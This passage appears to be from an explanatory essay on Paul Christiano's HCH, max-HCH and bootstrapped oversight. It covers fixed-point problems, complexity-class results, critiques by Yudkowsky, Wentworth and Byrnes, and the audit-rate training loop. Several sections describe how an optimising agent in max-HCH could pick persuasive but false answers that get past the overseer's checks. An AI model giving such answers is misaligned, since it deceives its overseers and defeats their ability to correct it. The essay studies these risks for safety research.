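| HCH with a predictor | A prediction of what the overseer would say after consulting the system | The answer |
| Max-HCH | A search for the answer the overseer would score highest after consulting the system | The score |

As with approval-based amplification, the search in max-HCH may find a real flaw in a plan that every copy of the engineer would have missed, or a false one that sounds convincing.

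Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH* also distinguishes max-HCH from a similar-sounding system in which A looks for the answer that HCH would score highest. In that system, the judge consults faithful copies of a person rather than replies that a learner chose to please the judge. Christiano thinks that system is much more likely to produce good actions. But ordinary training methods need example scores, and nobody can get one from HCH, whereas max-HCH needs only scores from a real person who consults a real system.

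### Three limits that are easy to run together

Christiano hopes that a well-trained system will approach the verdict of an overseer with unlimited time. This involves three idealisations, which have different effects.

The first is unlimited depth of consultation. Let HCH₀ be Hugh answering alone, HCH₁ be Hugh consulting HCH₀, HCH₂ be Hugh consulting HCH₁, and so on. For a chess question with 40 moves left on the counter, every level from the fortieth onwards gives the same correct answer. For the question to which Hugh always gives the opposite of the oracle's answer, the levels alternate between yes and no forever. The fixed point is a coin toss, which no level gives. Unlimited depth therefore has a clear meaning only for questions whose chains of consultation end.

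The second is perfect prediction. If P predicts Hugh perfectly at every step, HCH with P is a genuine case of considered judgment. A very good predictor may still fall far short of this. If a verdict depends on a thousand unchecked predictions, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 1 in 23,000. *Predicting HCH using expert advice* makes the related point that, although there is a natural notion of the best prediction of a human that available AI could give, using it does not in general lead to good predictions of HCH. The person consulting P can check its answers, so real errors need not build up in this way, but the accuracy of single predictions does not by itself determine how good the final verdict will be.

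The third limit, perfect optimisation, matters only for max-HCH, and it can make things worse. Suppose one possible reply in a million is false but so persuasive that the overseer would rate it above every honest reply. An agent that considers 100 random replies has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding one of these. An agent that considers ten million is almost certain to find one, and will choose it. A perfect optimiser finds them all. So the first two limits lead towards the overseer's considered judgment, where it exists, while the third leads towards whatever an assisted overseer rates highest. These are the same only if the overseer's consultations are good enough to expose the persuasive falsehoods.

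(Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply to max-HCH directly either, because a tiny change in two ratings can switch the agent from one reply to another. Kakutani's theorem, a generalisation that game theorists use to prove that equilibria exist, covers this case if the agent may choose at random between replies with equal ratings.)

None of the versions that use a real AI system can be more capable than that system. In *Humans consulting HCH*, Christiano says he doesn't know whether they can match it. He guesses that max-HCH probably can, and finds the other two "much dicier". He also sees a tension between capability and safety. A guarded overseer, who rejects anything she can't confirm, gets less out of the agent but is more likely to get actions that reflect her interests.

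### A tree of short lives and one long one

People often describe HCH as what a person would say after thinking for a very long time. That description fits the 2012 definition better, since H is one mind that keeps its memories for centuries. In HCH, each copy of Hugh works for a few days, then stops and passes on only what he has written down.

Suppose Hugh wants to prove a mathematical conjecture. He doesn't know how, but he sees that three smaller results would be enough, so he asks a copy of himself about each. The copy who receives the first may split it into three again. Another finds his piece easy and sends back a proof. Hugh reads the answers and either finishes the proof or asks something else. Because the copies communicate mainly by passing questions down the tree and answers back up, thousands of them may unknowingly prove the same small result in different parts of the tree,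 whereas a single mathematician who had worked on the conjecture for centuries would prove that result once and remember it.

She would also have become a better mathematician. Each copy of Hugh starts with the training Hugh had on the day the process began and has only a few days, which isn't long enough to become fluent in calculus. A copy can leave notes for the next one, as in the long calculation above, but notes hold only what he could put into words, and the feel for a subject that comes from years of practice is hard to write down. So the claim that HCH does as well as a long life of study needs its own argument. Some of the idea's supporters need only a weaker claim, that a large team of copies of a non-expert could be as capable as an expert.

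One advantage of the short lives is that each new copy of Hugh starts with Hugh's values, whereas a person who thinks for centuries may come to want different things.

### More than one solution

The chess argument worked because each question led only to simpler ones. Without the counter, there might be two positions from which the players can move back and forth, so that White wins from either one if White wins from the other. If J's answer is yes for both positions, or no for both, the person will confirm it. Both sets of answers satisfy J = R[J], although the correct result may be a draw. In the extreme case, the overseer just repeats the oracle's answer, so any answer is a fixed point.

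Some fixed points could be dangerous. Christiano imagines an answer V, which he calls a virus, that causes anyone who reads it to answer V, whatever the question was. If J answered every question with V, the person would consult J, read V and write V, so the equation would hold. In a comment on the 2018 edition of *Humans Consulting HCH*, cousin_it asked about the same possibility and a milder one, in which HCH is convinced that God exists but that nobody can communicate the proof.

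Christiano agreed that if the questions can form a loop, HCH has a class of solutions even after the human is specified. If one of these solutions is bad, he said, somebody has to rule it out, and he "wouldn't count on a method magically finding the answer".

He thinks the full virus is unlikely. Hugh can answer some questions without consulting anyone, and wouldn't reply to "What is two plus two?" with a strange block of text. It is also unclear whether any text has such power over a careful reader. It seems more plausible that a misleading answer would spread through related questions without taking over all of them. Searching through every possible answer increases the danger, because the search may find one that is persuasive but false. Max-HCH runs such a search each time the agent replies.

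Christiano gives two replies. One is to require that every chain of consultations end. For example, each question could carry a number, and a copy answering it could consult only on questions with a lower number. A copy that runs out of numbers could answer "I didn't know how to make progress on this". The chess argument then applies to every subject. Copies that can't consult give their own answers, and the answers one level up depend only on those, so there is only one solution. The rule excludes a virus that exists only because everyone is repeating it, but it doesn't stop a copy from inventing something misleading, or an agent in max-HCH from finding it.

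The other reply is that the overseer can have copies examine every step of the reasoning and then check those examinations, since the ideal case sets no limit on consultations. Christiano compares this with computing on unreliable hardware, where error correction helps only if its steps remove more errors than they add.

A moderate difference in how well people check replies can decide whether a deep tree is reliable or useless. Suppose, using made-up figures, that each copy asks three questions, makes an error of his own one time in a thousand, and is also led astray by any misleading reply he doesn't catch. If he catches 80% of misleading replies, errors from below multiply by about 0.6 at each level (3 × 0.2), and the error rate settles at about a quarter of one percent, however deep the tree is. If he catches only half, errors multiply by about 1.5 and grow from level to level until roughly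 three quarters of all answers are wrong.

Christiano's intuition is that careful people can remove errors faster than they introduce them. If they can't, he would fall back on questions that come to an end. Both replies are easier to accept for HCH, where mistakes are accidental, than for max-HCH, where the agent may have chosen an answer because it gets past the checks.

### What long reflection does to the overseer

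Even a unique, error-free answer would be of little use if deliberating had changed what the person cared about. Commenters immediately raised this problem with the 2012 definition. One imagined kidnapping Christiano, putting him in a box and telling him to spend the rest of his life deciding whether to cure a man called Brad of cancer. After ten years, Christiano might be resentful or mentally ill, and might give the wrong answer out of spite.

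Christiano answered that the emulated person would have unlimited computing power and would make himself a very pleasant place to work as one of his first tasks. He could also create a community of colleagues from copies of himself or emulations of other people. Christiano also raised the problem that an emulated person with an infinitely powerful computer would soon realise that his situation was hypothetical. Christiano said that if he made this discovery himself, his views about the moral importance of people in hypothetical situations would change.

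The commenter still worried that the person might begin by creating an attractive companion and end up putting off the problem forever. His early choices about his surroundings might also change his character, so small differences at the start could lead to very different answers. Another objection in the same discussion was that people's real values may be largely selfish, in which case the emulated people might decide that the AI should benefit them and not the living people who built it.

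When Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014, he called the 2012 process "truly outlandish" and said value change was a particularly severe problem for it. He thought the problem was much less severe for an overseer who thinks for a few hours, perhaps at her own desk under normal conditions. A few hours is too short for her values to change much, and it leaves less time for strange lines of thought. Her deliberation is also much easier for an agent to predict.

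HCH keeps each copy's deliberation short, but the tree as a whole can still reach a surprising conclusion. If a thousand copies each add a step to an argument that living people don't matter, the last copy, after only a day's work, may receive a complete argument that is hard to fault. A copy who knows that his assistants are imitations might also guess that he is one himself. His views could then change in the way Christiano expected his own to, without centuries of reflection.

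For practical systems, Christiano proposes extending the overseer gradually. The first overseer is an ordinary person with an afternoon to deliberate. Later ones have more time, more capable assistants and perhaps more exotic forms of help. He argues that small changes are more predictable than one large one, and that each overseer can use the assistants she already has to examine the next change before it happens. He expects the overseer's values to stay the same through these changes.

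For this to work, each overseer must recognise a real improvement and approve of it. People routinely meet that condition when they decide to sleep on a difficult choice or ask a colleague's opinion. The condition is harder to meet over a long series of steps, because each overseer judges the next change by her own values. If those values have already shifted slightly, she may approve a change that the first overseer would have refused.

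## How much thinking many short consultations can add up to

When each overseer stays close to an ordinary person with a day or so to think, bootstrapped oversight is useful only if many short stretches of work, connected by questions and answers, can replace a long stretch of thought by one mind. In the chess example they could, because looking one move ahead was enough for perfect play. Computer scientists have tools for working out how much this method can solve, and with an idealised overseer it can solve a great deal. Researchers disagree about whether it works for people who have to understand what they are doing.

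### What an idealised overseer can reach

A complexity class is a set of problems that a computer can solve within some limit on time or memory. The limit depends on the size of the problem, *n*, which is roughly the number of characters it takes to write the problem down.

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Computer scientists call this polynomial time. PSPACE limits the program's memory in the same way but puts no limit on its running time, which can be enormous. For example, a memory of 100 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, has 2^100 possible arrangements, or about 10^30, and a program may pass through all of them before it stops. EXP allows the number of steps to grow exponentially. R contains every problem that some program is certain to settle eventually, with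 no limit on time or memory. (Some problems are outside even R. For example, no program can tell correctly, for every program, whether it will ever stop.)

Each of these classes contains the ones before it. Mathematicians have proved that EXP is larger than P. Most believe that PSPACE is larger than P too, but nobody has proved it.

Irving and colleagues introduced this way of comparing supervision schemes in their paper on debate. Hubinger (2020) applied it to several other schemes in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*. He assumes that the overseer can solve exactly the problems in P by herself, that she can consult the model during training and get an immediate reply, and that the model can be as powerful as it needs to be. A scheme reaches a class if, for every problem in the class, the overseer has some polynomial-time procedure under which any optimal model gives the right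 answers.

She may have no way to check those answers, but she trusts them because she knows the model is optimal and she can work out what an optimal model would say. Irving and colleagues had pointed out that debate reaches a much smaller class of problems if one counts only those whose answers the judge could verify.

The table shows the results after a follow-up in which Hubinger raised several schemes from PSPACE to EXP.

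| Class | Limit on the program | Schemes that reach it |
|---|---|---|
| P | Polynomial time | Imitating an unaided person |
| PSPACE | Polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | Exponential time | Imitative amplification, approval-based amplification, recursive reward modeling |
| R | None, if the program always stops | Imitative amplification with pointers to stored text |

These are lower bounds, so a scheme may be able to do better than the bound in its row. Hubinger was reasonably confident of his proofs but noted that he isn't a complexity theorist.

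### One step per person

The PSPACE proof uses a Turing machine, a very simple model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a short table of rules. At each step, the machine looks up the rule for its current state and the symbol under the head. The rule specifies what to write, which way to move the head and what state to enter. The machine stops when it reaches a state marked "accept" or "reject". A Turing machine can still compute anything an ordinary program can.

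Every problem in PSPACE has a Turing machine that solves it on a tape of polynomial length. The overseer uses that machine as follows:

1. If she receives the original problem, she writes down the machine's starting tape and state, asks the model what the machine will eventually answer, and repeats the reply.
2. If she receives a tape and a state, she carries out one step of the machine. If the machine stops, she reports whether it accepted or rejected.
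3. If it hasn't stopped, she asks the model about the new tape and state, and repeats the reply.

For example, suppose the machine checks whether a row of symbols contains an even number of 1s, and the row is 11. It starts in the state "even". The first person sets up the tape and asks the second about it. The second reads a 1, changes the state to "odd", moves the head along and asks the third. The third reads the other 1, changes the state back to "even", moves the head along and asks the fourth. The fourth finds a blank cell and the state "even", so she answers "accept", and the other three pass her answer back.

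Each person only has to look up one rule and copy a tape of manageable length. An optimal model gives whatever answer the overseer would give with its help, so the answers are right for the same reason as in the chess argument, with steps left to run replacing moves left to play. With a 100-cell tape, the chain could be more than 10^30 people long, although each person does only a few minutes' work.

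For harder problems the tape may become too long to copy, so in the follow-up the overseer sees only a few cells at a time. Someone asks her what state the machine is in at step *i* and what symbol is under the head. She asks the model for the state and symbol at step *i* − 1 and for the symbols in the two neighbouring cells, then applies the rule. She can trace any other cell back one step similarly. Every question leads to questions about an earlier step, until they reach the starting tape, which she knows. To solve the original problem, she calculates a step by which the machine must have stopped and asks about its state then. The method reaches EXP because even an enormous step number, such as 2^100 with its 31 digits, is short to write.

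In these procedures the overseer produces an answer, whereas in bootstrapped oversight she rates the agent's answer. Hubinger carries the proof over by having her rate each reply by its closeness to the answer she would have given. In symbols, the rating of a reply *x* to a question *q* is

r(*x*) = −d(*x*, H(*q*; A))

where H(*q*; A) is the overseer's own answer after consulting the agent A, and d is a distance that is zero only when the two answers are the same. The reply with the highest rating is then H(*q*; A), so an agent that maximises its rating gives the same answers as one that imitates the assisted overseer. The overseer has to be able to calculate the distance in polynomial time, which she can do here because the answers are short. The same trick works inside a one-step version of recursive reward modeling.

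This kind of rating penalises even answers that are better than the overseer's own. Hubinger's proof shows that approval-based amplification can reach EXP if the overseer rates answers this way, but it doesn't cover an overseer who rates highly whatever impresses her.

### Strong HCH and pointers

A person in ordinary HCH can't work with more text than she can read. Christiano's strong HCH avoids this limit by letting people refer to text without reading it. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* explains how this could work for people who each have 15 minutes. (Ought is a research organisation that studied how to divide a large piece of thinking into small tasks.)

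A pointer is a label that stands for stored text. A worker who receives the question "What is #1 times #2?" can open either label to see the number, or pass both to her assistants unopened. A group could sort a list of a million entries by passing parts of it around, even though nobody could read the whole list in 15 minutes. In strong HCH, people can also send follow-up messages to an assistant they have already consulted, and the assistant continues the earlier conversation.

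In Hubinger's proof, each cell of the machine's tape becomes a note with pointers to the notes on either side. The overseer opens one note, carries out one step, and passes on a pointer, so the tape can be as long as the problem needs without making each step take longer. This works for any machine that is certain to stop, so imitative amplification with strong HCH reaches every problem in R. Ought similarly says of its own schemes that recursion and pointers are enough to run any program if each person is responsible for a single step.

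### An optimum that no machine reaches

A commenter on Hubinger's post argued that these results undermine the case for the schemes' safety. Nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, at least as the problems get larger. The ideal versions of the schemes solve such problems, assuming that PSPACE is larger than P, so nobody can build them. But the existing safety arguments are about the ideal versions, so they don't show that the systems people train will be safe.

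With the 100-cell tape, an optimal model has to give the end point of a 10^30-step calculation in a single reply. A supercomputer doing a billion billion steps per second would take about 40,000 years to run that calculation. With 200 cells, it would take far longer than the age of the universe.

Another commenter replied that the complexity classes are an analogy. Irving and colleagues had replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program to gain some intuition about real judges, who are much harder to describe. People can't solve everything in P. The commenter couldn't multiply a trillion numbers, which is an easy problem in terms of complexity, but could solve any logic puzzle of a certain kind with fewer than ten clauses, although large ones are thought to be intractable. If people could solve everything in P and machines could solve nothing else, no machine could solve a problem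 that people can't.

The same commenter said that trained models won't be literally optimal, but that it is still useful to know what would happen if they were. Researchers reasonably place more trust in a learning method when someone has proved that it would find the best solution with unlimited computing power.

This is a good reason to study the optimum, but it doesn't answer the worry about safety, because a nearly optimal model's answers may still be far from correct. In the relay, everyone repeats what they hear from the next person, so one wrong step can turn "accept" into "reject" at the top. A safety argument for a trained system therefore has to cover what happens when the model gets some questions wrong.

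### A tree of a billion days

A smaller example is easier to compare with human work. In a comment on *Humans Consulting HCH*, cousin_it suggested a tree with ten levels, in which each person thinks for one day and can put ten questions to the level below. One person at the top consults ten, who consult a hundred, and so on down to a billion:

1 + 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000,000 = 1,111,111,111 people

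So the tree contains 1,111,111,111 person-days, or about three million years. If a career lasts 10,000 working days, this is more than 111,000 careers. People at the bottom level, who can't consult anyone, do about 90% of the work.

Asked for the hardest problem this tree could solve, Christiano said the answer depends on the person. He guessed that it was roughly like going from no calculus to general relativity, at least if people can use pointers. He added that it was hard to know and most people were less optimistic.

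Physicists took about 230 years to get from the first publications on calculus to general relativity, so the tree has plenty of time in total, but each person in it has at most a day. cousin_it doubted that this was enough even for calculus, and asked Christiano to describe what people at different levels would typically do.

Christiano (2019) discusses almost the same problem in *Capability amplification* and calls it hard. A group of people, each with one day and no knowledge of calculus, has to write a very good textbook on general relativity. In the most natural approaches, at least one of them would have to understand the theory, and a day may not be enough. Otherwise the understanding has to be spread across many people who together write correctly about a theory none of them understands.

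### The ceiling set by the model

In practice, a trained model would stand in for a tree of a billion people, so the model's ability limits how good the answers can be. In max-HCH, the overseer can't reward an answer that the learner never finds, and the learner's replies when she consults it have the same limit. The version with a predictor has a similar limit, because the predictor produces all of its answers.

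The ceiling applies to the trained model's own answers, but a person who consults the model several times may do better than the model in one reply. In Christiano's example, someone wants to know whether salt or sugar is more soluble in water, and the model answers "I don't know". She asks it how to measure solubility, then how much of each substance dissolves in a litre. The answers are 360 grams of salt and 2 kilograms of sugar, so she concludes that sugar is about six times more soluble. Christiano calls this capability amplification, using a system many times to produce better behaviour than it can produce alone.

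If training then teaches the model to give the better answer directly, the person can start from this stronger model and repeat the process. But the new model still has to be one that designers can build. Christiano gives the example of a ten-layer network. Repeated amplification may lead from a poor network of that size to a good one, but it can't produce behaviour that no ten-layer network is capable of.

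It may not reach the best ten-layer network either. Christiano defines an "obstruction" as a division of the possible systems into a lower and an upper group, where no amount of amplification takes a system from the lower group to the upper one. He notes that if people can't find a way for copies of a person to do a task together, they also can't find an amplification procedure that leads to a system able to do it, which is a reason to run experiments with human teams. He thought the obstruction most worth testing was a concept slightly too complicated for any one team member to understand in the time available.

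### Following rules without understanding them

Christiano calls a scheme universal if, with enough people and time, it can carry out any kind of reasoning that works. A scheme would not be universal if some kind of reasoning works but people can't understand it, however they divide it up. He thinks the safety of these schemes depends largely on whether they are universal.

The Turing machine proofs don't settle this, because they require so little of the overseer. Even Christiano's four-year-old, whose considered judgment about politics is worth little, could perhaps learn to look up a rule and change a symbol. A large enough group of such children could run any program somebody else had written, including one that makes excellent political decisions.

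Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, makes this the centre of his criticism in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018). He compares HCH to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows only English follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols to produce good replies in Chinese. The whole room may understand Chinese, but the man inside can't use that understanding to order the food he likes. Similarly, if a tree of well-meaning people runs a program that none of them understands, their good intentions have no influence on what it does.

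Yudkowsky asked how a group of people who each live for one day, and who can learn algebra in that day but not much more, would invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses information about how sharply the error curves in each direction. He admitted that the method was already out of date, but he chose it because he knew of no everyday comparison that would explain it well enough for someone to use it in a design. He could see how the group might invent it by blindly running a powerful AI program, but not how they would do so with any understanding they could use to keep the result safe. The one-day limit came from his understanding of Christiano's plan, in which Christiano couldn't collect enough training examples if each one took a person a month.

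He was even more doubtful about starting with agents less capable than an average person, which he thought was the realistic case. He wasn't sure that any number of people with an IQ of 90, each working for one day, would ever invent the wheel.

In another of his examples, a Go network plays somewhat better when it runs for longer, but stops improving after a while. Engineers could save time by training a second network to start from where the first had got to after 100 rounds, and then running that one for longer, but this wouldn't take it past the point where it stops improving on its own. AlphaGo did keep improving, because it could learn from who won each game, which the rules of Go determine. In HCH, nothing outside the group provides such feedback, so the method works only if the people in it would eventually become very wise by their own efforts.

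Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as she likes. He didn't see this as a serious objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even with only a short time each. He also denied assuming that well-meaning parts always make a well-meaning whole. In his view, a system becomes dangerous because something in it searches hard for the wrong thing. He hoped to start with weak agents that contain no such search, combine them in ways that don't introduce one, and repeat the process.

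He accepted that a tree of well-meaning agents could still carry out a dangerous search, and that this would put the project "back to square one". So the dispute is about whether people can divide hard thinking into parts that they understand. Christiano wanted to settle it by finding and trying simple tasks on which the two expected different results.

Planning the division in advance might make the parts understandable. A research team could write a manual on how to break questions down, test it on many people, and train workers to follow it. The workers would then benefit from years of study that they couldn't fit into a day. But the more closely they follow the manual, the more the scheme depends on the team having anticipated every serious problem, and one attraction of HCH was that people could use their own judgment when something unexpected came up.

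Ought describes a related difficulty, in which each worker may do something that looks sensible given what she can see, but the whole computation goes wrong because nobody can see all of it. Ought suggests giving workers a command that turns the entire tree of questions and answers into an object they can inspect. But the tree would be far too large for one person, so they would have to divide up the inspection too. If the group isn't yet good at solving problems in pieces, it may not be able to work out why the computation went wrong.

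### When people tried it

Ought tested the simplest arrangement with people. One person worked for about five minutes on a problem from Project Euler, a collection of mathematical programming puzzles, and wrote her thoughts in a shared document. The next person continued from there. According to a participant's account, passed on by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, the notes were mostly useless. People spent their five minutes trying to catch up and often repeated earlier work. Eventually someone, usually the same person, would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in five minutes.

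This result is discouraging, though the test was small and used a relay rather than a tree. Five minutes is also much less than a day, so catching up with the notes takes a larger share of the time. A defender of the method said that nobody had expected a small group to succeed without further tricks. Ought had planned from early on to use larger trees, reuse earlier answers and automate some of the decomposition. Another commenter asked whether this meant the method could work even if no human team ever demonstrated it, and the defender agreed. This position is consistent, but it makes experiments with people much less useful for deciding whether the method can work.

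Wentworth thinks the result was predictable from ordinary working life. He compares HCH to an infinite bureaucracy, in what he calls a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions. He says most people in real bureaucracies are decent and want to help, but bureaucracies still work badly because it is hard to divide a job well and to explain each part to the person doing it.

His most useful example is a contract. A business owner knows what she wants from a deal but knows little law, while her lawyer knows the law but has only a rough idea of what she wants. Wentworth expects that an owner who was also a legal expert would get a better contract than the two of them would together. People have had this problem for centuries and could make a lot of money by solving it. An overseer who consults a more knowledgeable agent is in much the same position as the owner.

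One objection to Wentworth is that copies of one person all want the same thing. In economic theory, much of the waste in organisations comes from people with different interests, who may hide information or take credit for others' work. HCH would remove those motives and provide unlimited free labour. Wentworth replied that he had worked in companies of about 20 people who shared a goal and still had plenty of trouble coordinating.

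Another commenter supported him with a story from a shared house during the Covid pandemic. The housemates trusted one another but spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do. They then agreed that everyone could do as they liked and pay the house a fixed price for each unit of infection risk, which greatly reduced the arguing. Nobody had been cheating, but they had found it hard to tell how much each activity mattered to someone else.

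An engineer in the same discussion described why some projects can't be divided into separate tasks. He had worked on devices that combined lasers, electronics and software. Sometimes the best solution to a laser problem was to change the algorithm, and sometimes the best solution to a chip problem was to notice that the customer needed something slightly different. Someone given only the laser problem wouldn't think to change the algorithm, because she would never have seen it.

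Wentworth accepts that many problems divide well. Factories and competitive markets depend on this, and mathematics may divide well too. But he argues that supervising AI in general requires almost every problem and subproblem to divide well, and that a single one that doesn't may spoil the result. This requirement seems too strong for bootstrapped oversight, because an overseer who can't divide a question can give the proposal a low rating and wait for a simpler one, though she then gets less work out of the agent.

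### Can an imitation learn?

In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes draws on Yudkowsky's and Wentworth's arguments. He thinks systems built by repeated amplification would be about as relevant to the future of superintelligent AI as internet search engines are. He gives another reason in *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026), arguing that a model trained to imitate people can't imitate how they learn over months and years.

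In one of Byrnes's examples, a program teaches itself to play the Atari game Breakout. Its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, change over a million rounds of practice. A second model watches this training and learns to predict the program's next move. The engineers then freeze the second model's weights and have it continue on its own. To imitate the learner faithfully, it would have to reproduce the effect of all those weight changes without changing its own weights. Byrnes thinks this is possible for a small number of learning steps but not for millions.

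Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. A language model might imitate Joe well as he is today, or as he would be after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. But it couldn't imitate the learning that takes him from one to the other, at least not well enough to follow him through years of building a new field. If Byrnes is right, giving each imitated person in HCH a year instead of a day wouldn't help much, because she would write longer notes without becoming an expert.

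Byrnes proposes training a language model on text with all trace of linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its prompt. He says nobody has run this test, and he predicts that the model couldn't answer hard questions that go beyond the books. The ideas in linear algebra depend on one another, so a sentence about eigenvectors means nothing to a reader who doesn't understand matrices. A student gradually changes as she studies, and after a few weeks the sentence makes sense to her, but the model reads the whole prompt with the same weights each time it produces a word.

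A commenter answered that a language model doesn't have to understand everything in one pass, because it can write notes to itself. It could work out a useful description of a matrix, write it down, and build on it for the next idea. Trial-and-error training could teach it to write explanations suited to how it reads. Byrnes replied that such notes are just another textbook, and that no textbook would explain eigenvectors to the model quickly enough. The commenter still thought that a suitable explanation might exist for a future model, and that automating AI research might not require learning a subject as deep as linear algebra from scratch.

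Another reader worried that, ten years ago, the same argument would have seemed to rule out a model doing eight hours of expert work. Byrnes said that a person could do eight-hour programming tasks without learning anything new if they had read as much code as these models have. That may be true, but it makes his view hard to test on ordinary tasks, because he can describe any success as a new combination of familiar ideas. The linear algebra experiment would be much more informative, since the researchers would know exactly which ideas the model had never seen.

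A commenter on the companion essay suggested that the pessimists' view may already be out of date, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had probably solved an open problem from FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics questions. This is some evidence against a low limit on what a model can do with fixed weights and a long chain of written reasoning. It is weaker evidence about amplification, because OpenAI didn't build the model by starting with a weak agent and having people break problems down for it.

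Developers are also working on models that continue to learn after their initial training. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) write in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field largely treats this as managing what is in the model's context, the approach Byrnes considers inadequate. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, still describe learning new skills without losing old ones as a fundamental challenge. But according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said there was some evidence that the problem is easier than it looks, and Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

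Byrnes expects someone to build an AI system that does learn in this way, using a learning algorithm that keeps changing the system's weights. Bootstrapped oversight allows this kind of learning, because the agent's weights change whenever its designers train it on new ratings. During that training, the agent might acquire a concept that no overseer has. An overseer would then have to learn the concept from the agent, in the time she has to rate its answer, before she could judge the answer.

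## Training the agent on judgments it helped to make

Christiano plans to have the overseer rate a small random share of the agent's proposals, and to train the agent on those ratings so that it learns to predict them. The agent helps her choose the ratings, so each round of training also gives her a better assistant for the next round.

### The loop

For the engineer in charge of the company's database, training would go as follows:

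1. The agent proposes the action for which it predicts the highest rating, such as moving customers' addresses into a separate table.
2. In most cases, the system carries the action out.
3. With a small probability *p*, called the audit rate, the system holds the action back and asks the engineer to rate it. She can consult the agent while she decides.
4. The system stores the proposal with her rating, and training adjusts the agent so that its predictions move closer to her verdicts.
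5. Each reply the agent gave her counts as a proposal too, so the system asks her to rate that reply with the same probability *p*.

Suppose the agent predicted 0.8 for the address change, and the engineer rates the change 0.2 because of the invoice problem. Training then lowers the agent's predictions for changes that would break other programs. It also makes the agent more likely to mention such problems when she next asks for flaws.

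At first the agent's replies are close to random, so the engineer ignores them and judges alone. Once the agent can answer simple questions, she can use its answers to judge slightly harder proposals, and the agent then learns from those verdicts. These stages follow from running the same loop for longer, so nobody has to schedule them.

Ratings go out of date. Before the agent was able to find the invoice problem, the engineer might have rated the same change 0.8. An agent that keeps training on that rating learns to satisfy a less well-informed overseer, so the designers have to favour recent ratings or ask her to rate the change again.

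### How much of the overseer's time it takes

Let *h* be the hours the engineer spends on one judgment, *b* the number of consultations she makes during it, and T the average human time per proposed action. With probability *p* she judges the action, which takes *h* hours. She also receives *b* replies, and each of those costs T hours on average because the system treats it like any other action. So

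T = p(h + bT)

which gives

T = ph / (1 − bp)

With an audit rate of 1%, one hour per judgment and three consultations, T is 0.01/0.97 hours, or about 37 seconds. When the engineer judges a proposal, the whole chain of judgments takes her about an hour and two minutes on average. Judging every reply two levels down took 13 hours in the earlier example.

The formula gives a finite answer only if *bp* is below 1. At an audit rate of 1%, 50 consultations per judgment raise the average to 72 seconds, and 99 raise it to an hour. With 100, each judgment leads on average to one more, and the expected time is infinite. If the engineer judged everything herself, one consultation per judgment would be enough to make it infinite.

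At 37 seconds per action, judging an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would take about 103 hours of human work, or 13 engineers working eight-hour days. The designers would have to lower the audit rate as the agent did more work, and the agent would then have to learn more from each verdict.

Collecting many quick judgments and only a few slow ones might save time. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues tried this in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), with about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people. In one task, people judged estimates such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. They had 15 seconds to answer, another minute to revise, and three more minutes to revise again. In the other task, they judged whether politicians' statements were true and could search the web.

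The extra time improved people's accuracy less than Evans and colleagues had expected, and differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise. The researchers concluded that their dataset was probably not a good test of the idea. It therefore remains unclear whether quick ratings could replace many of the engineer's slow ones.

### Training on the questions people actually ask

The loop also depends on which questions the overseer judges. In Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano imagines using a very powerful prediction algorithm to build a machine that answers any question. The machine keeps a log of past questions and answers, and it responds to a new question by predicting what comes next in the log. In 1% of cases, a person answers a training question with the machine's help, and her answer goes into the log.

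Choosing training questions at random from all possible computer files is the simplest method, but it fails because nearly all such files are meaningless. A predictor could be wrong about every question that makes sense and still be right about 99.999% of the files. The person's answers could change too. If she received random characters all day and then a clear question about scientific method, she might reasonably suspect a trick and answer differently.

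Christiano solves this by having the predictor supply the training questions as well. Each log entry starts with a 0 or a 1. An entry that starts with 0 contains a question and its answer, so the predictor learns to answer questions. An entry that starts with 1 contains only a question that somebody asked the machine, so the predictor learns what people ask. To get a training question, the system adds a 1 to the log and lets the predictor continue. The person answers that question, and one of the questions she asks the machine while answering can become a new entry that starts with 1.

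If the predictions are good, the training questions have the same distribution as the questions the machine receives in use. Requests from outside would presumably have to be logged too, or the predictor could end up producing a narrow set of questions that lead only to one another.

If the agent already has real work, the engineer can use a simpler method and rate a random sample of its proposals, which will be typical of what it proposes. But she will rate very few of its replies. At an audit rate of 1%, 10,000 actions give her 100 proposals to rate. While rating them she receives 300 replies, of which she rates about three. She rates a reply about another reply roughly once in 110,000 actions. The agent would therefore get plenty of practice at proposing actions but almost none at giving advice, even though her verdicts depend on that advice.

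The designers could audit replies more often than proposals. If they still audited 1% of proposals but 20% of replies, the engineer would rate about 150 replies for every 100 proposals. The average time per action would rise from 37 to 90 seconds, which seems acceptable. Christiano's procedure with two learning programs does something similar, since it always allows a challenge to proposals from the operator's own helpers.

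### How large each step can be

The loop works only if the overseer can judge what the agent proposes. More exactly, the next agent must not be more capable than the present overseer can judge with the present agent's help. If A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on are the abilities of successive agents, and G(A) is the greatest ability the overseer can judge when an agent of ability A assists her, the condition for each step is

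Aₙ₊₁ ≤ G(Aₙ)

A single number for ability is a simplification, because an agent may be far ahead of her in one subject and behind in another. But it is enough to show how much depends on G.

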